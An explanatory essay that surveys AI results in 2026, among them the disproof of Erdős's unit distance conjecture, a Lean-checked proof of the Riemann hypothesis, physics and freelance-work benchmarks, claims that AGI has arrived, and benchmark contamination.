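A rescaled grid does better. For example, 65 is the sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so most points in a large grid have 16 others at a distance of √65. If the grid is shrunk until that distance is one unit, its n points form about 8n pairs one unit apart. With larger numbers in place of 65, Erdős could get n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The C/log log n term shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

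The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ stays fixed as n grows. According to OpenAI (2026), the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős's construction treats each grid point as a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these complex numbers with more elaborate number systems, in which many more differences between points have the same length. Number theorists already knew how to build such systems, but nobody had used them to solve this problem.

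OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, and gave it the problem as one of a collection of Erdős's questions. Nine mathematicians went through the proof and simplified it. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and that people then worked with another AI system to improve the presentation. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, wrote that he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*.

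Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, explained that people had missed the answer because finding it required a mathematician to spend a long time trying to disprove something Erdős firmly believed, persist with unfamiliar number systems, and know a good deal of number theory. Few people met all these conditions, but the model did.

Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample and not a proof, since he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things until it got lucky. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need. If k bits of hints are enough, and the expert then takes time t to finish, the difficulty is roughly:

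2^k + t

The first term is there because an expert without hints could try all 2^k possible hints. The hint "look for a counterexample" might take only one bit, although it would have surprised most experts. Gowers guessed that the full list of hints for this problem would be fairly short, but he also expected AI to soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

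In October, OpenAI's AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the most famous open problem in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the proof.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a particular function equals zero, and it limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. For example, it implies that the standard estimate of the number of primes below a trillion, which is about 37.6 billion, is off by at most about 1.1 million.

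Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already written in Lean, so nobody had changed a definition to make the task easier. Several proof checkers then accepted the argument, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

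These checks establish that the hypothesis is true, but they don't help anyone understand why. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The proof came much sooner than most people expected. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had put the chance of anyone solving another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year at 10%. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Evidently, even experts are poor judges of what machines can't yet do.

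The Riemann proof is weaker evidence of what a machine can do alone than the unit distance result is. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observes that the proof seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, while most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The proof does show that a mathematician and a machine together can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years.

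*TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested AI more systematically, giving five agents 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out a task in many steps. Each agent attempted the problems under realistic conditions and again in isolation.

| Model | Solved under realistic conditions | Solved in isolation |
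|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. Graders first marked several wrong, then discovered that the errors were in the human solutions. Because the results for all 50 problems were public, this test gives a success rate, which a single famous proof can't. But every problem was well defined, so a physicist had already decided what to calculate.

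### Ordinary work

Williams raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence needed to settle the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. In that case, the same model might solve the hardest mathematical problems and struggle to plan a wedding.

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues tested AI agents on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects that people had paid for. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

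A score of 41.3% is closer to human performance than it looks, because if two equally good professionals did the same projects and judges never called a tie, each would match or beat the other only half the time on average. Still, Astra has a combination of strengths and weaknesses that no human has: it solved nearly all the physics problems but did worse than the professional on about four in five freelance projects.

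Epoch AI ran a stricter test the same month, using tasks from its own staff's work. None of six recent models met its standard for employees on any task. When people graded the results against that standard, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of Astra, averaged 65%. The two models score roughly the same on Epoch AI's index of ordinary benchmarks, so those benchmarks did not capture a large difference in how useful the models were.

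Most people wouldn't meet Epoch AI's standard either, so the test doesn't show that the models are below the typical human level at research. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. The kinds of mistake are more informative than the scores. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better human work. In mathematics, a program like Lean can reject a bad attempt and the model can try again, but nobody has a program that can tell whether a research report has missed the point.

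### Claims that AGI has arrived

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called the release the start of the AGI era and said, speaking for himself, "I do think we're there". Goldfeder and colleagues cite a similar announcement from 2023.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition of AGI or a test for it. It compares Astra's published results with the many tests researchers have proposed, and notes that none is generally accepted. Whether the claim is true depends heavily on which test one chooses.

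Astra does best on tests of learning. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent has to explore an unfamiliar environment without instructions, work out the goal, and reach it. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. The scores differ because such tests measure a model together with the software around it, much as a person's score would depend on whether they could keep notes. The higher score is strong evidence of efficient learning, which Chollet equates with intelligence. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

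The claim fails by the definition in OpenAI's own charter, which describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could fully assess this, because the list of tasks keeps growing. But tests can show that a system falls short even if they could never prove that it qualifies. Astra fell short of the professional on about 79% of the freelance projects, all of which people can do at a computer.

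Other tests need new experiments. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies' claims, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested sending a machine into a stranger's kitchen to make coffee, which a language model can't attempt unless someone connects it to a robot.

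Huang and Brockman were therefore right if AGI means the ability to learn unfamiliar puzzles as efficiently as a person, but wrong if it means human-level AI.

### Leaked answers

Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability because models may have seen the answers during training. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from public software projects, on which the best systems scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after its staff found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which includes private code, leading models at first scored only about 23%, although Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that this test is also harder.

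OpenAI's audit also examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith treat these flaws as a further reason to distrust high scores, but tests that reject correct solutions make a model look worse than it is, and only the leaked solutions make it look better.

Landgrebe and Smith cite other evidence that test questions leaked into training data. In one experiment, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the hidden option. This is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. Landgrebe and Smith also invoke Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Companies that compete on a benchmark have a strong incentive to train for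 it.

These are good reasons not to take a score on an old public test at face value. But as Landgrebe and Smith concede, a faulty test doesn't show that the ability is absent.

Open problems are the best available test of the prediction that machines will fail on material absent from their training, because no one has a proof that could have leaked into the training data. Before May 2026, a model that repeated what mathematicians had written about unit distances would have supported Erdős's conjecture, since most experts believed it. In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known claim in algebra. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several mathematicians independently verified the result. The physics calculations in TheoPhysEval were also unpublished.

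A different system has also repeated much of the unit distance discovery. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a multi-agent system, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, that worked on the problem without internet access. The system went through 15 rounds of exploration, carrying failed attempts and partial results from each round to the next. Its 22-page draft had the same central structure as OpenAI's proof, which makes it less likely that the original success was a fluke of one model.

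Sceptics can fairly reply that the ingredients were in the training data. Alon and colleagues trace the main ideas to earlier mathematicians, and Gowers thinks many of them were already in the literature. But human mathematicians also learn from the literature and get credit for combining old ideas in new ways.

Landgrebe and Smith could better reply that mathematics has fixed rules, while their argument was always about open-ended situations that no model can fully capture. New proofs refute the idea that machines can only repeat what they have seen, but they don't address that argument. The freelance projects test it more directly, because clients' requests don't come with precise rules. Agents completed these projects at a professional standard 41.3% of the time, which is far too often for machines that can't cope with anything new but still below human performance.

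The mathematical evidence also has a selection effect. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of problems and announced the famous one that it solved. An observer who hears only about successes can't infer how often the model fails, just as people can't infer from their own existence how often evolution produces intelligence. This doesn't weaken the evidence that the model can solve such a problem, but fixed sets of tasks, such as the 50 calculations or the freelance projects, are better evidence of reliability.

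### Decoys

A correct proof is a real proof even if the AI system that produced it is, as van Rooij and colleagues argue, a "decoy" that only seems human-like. The model that disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture succeeded partly because it did not behave like most mathematicians, who had spent their time trying to prove the conjecture.

The charge has more force where people judge work by how it looks. Landgrebe and Smith cite studies in which AI systems grading other systems' answers favoured longer ones and were swayed by citations and formatting, whether or not the content was correct. A report can look like expert work and still miss the main finding, which is close to what Epoch AI saw. Van Rooij and Guest accept that AI may match people on well-defined tasks, so the mathematical results don't contradict them. Their view that AI can't be reliable across many domains hasn't been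 refuted so far, but quickly rising scores on the Remote Labor Index are evidence against it.

### What still depends on brains

AI systems running on silicon chips have proved theorems, done calculations in theoretical physics and learned unfamiliar games, so these abilities don't require living neurons. This conclusion doesn't depend on the thought experiment of replacing a brain's cells one by one, or on the physical Church–Turing thesis. Neurons might still matter for abilities that no machine has shown, so these results don't settle whether intelligence as a whole requires them.

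Existing AI systems also weaken the case that intelligence needs a body, since they reached the top level of mathematics without one. But a body seems least likely to matter for abstract reasoning. If a machine with little physical experience passed Wozniak's coffee test, that would be much stronger evidence.

The brain is still the only existence proof for full human breadth. A person can learn mathematics, run a household and notice when a report has missed the point, all with the same brain. Adding up what different machines have done doesn't show that one machine can do it all. The AGI Society makes this point about OpenAI's work in September on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids. A more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra put it into a form that a computer could check.

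General superhuman capability has no existence proof of either kind. Machines have now solved mathematical problems that the best people had failed to solve, which is direct evidence of superhuman performance on those particular tasks. Expecting the same in every field is still extrapolation. The projects that agents still fail may be the hardest ones, so the rise in their score from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months may not continue. Even a score of 100% would show only that machines did each job at least as well as the professional who was paid for it.
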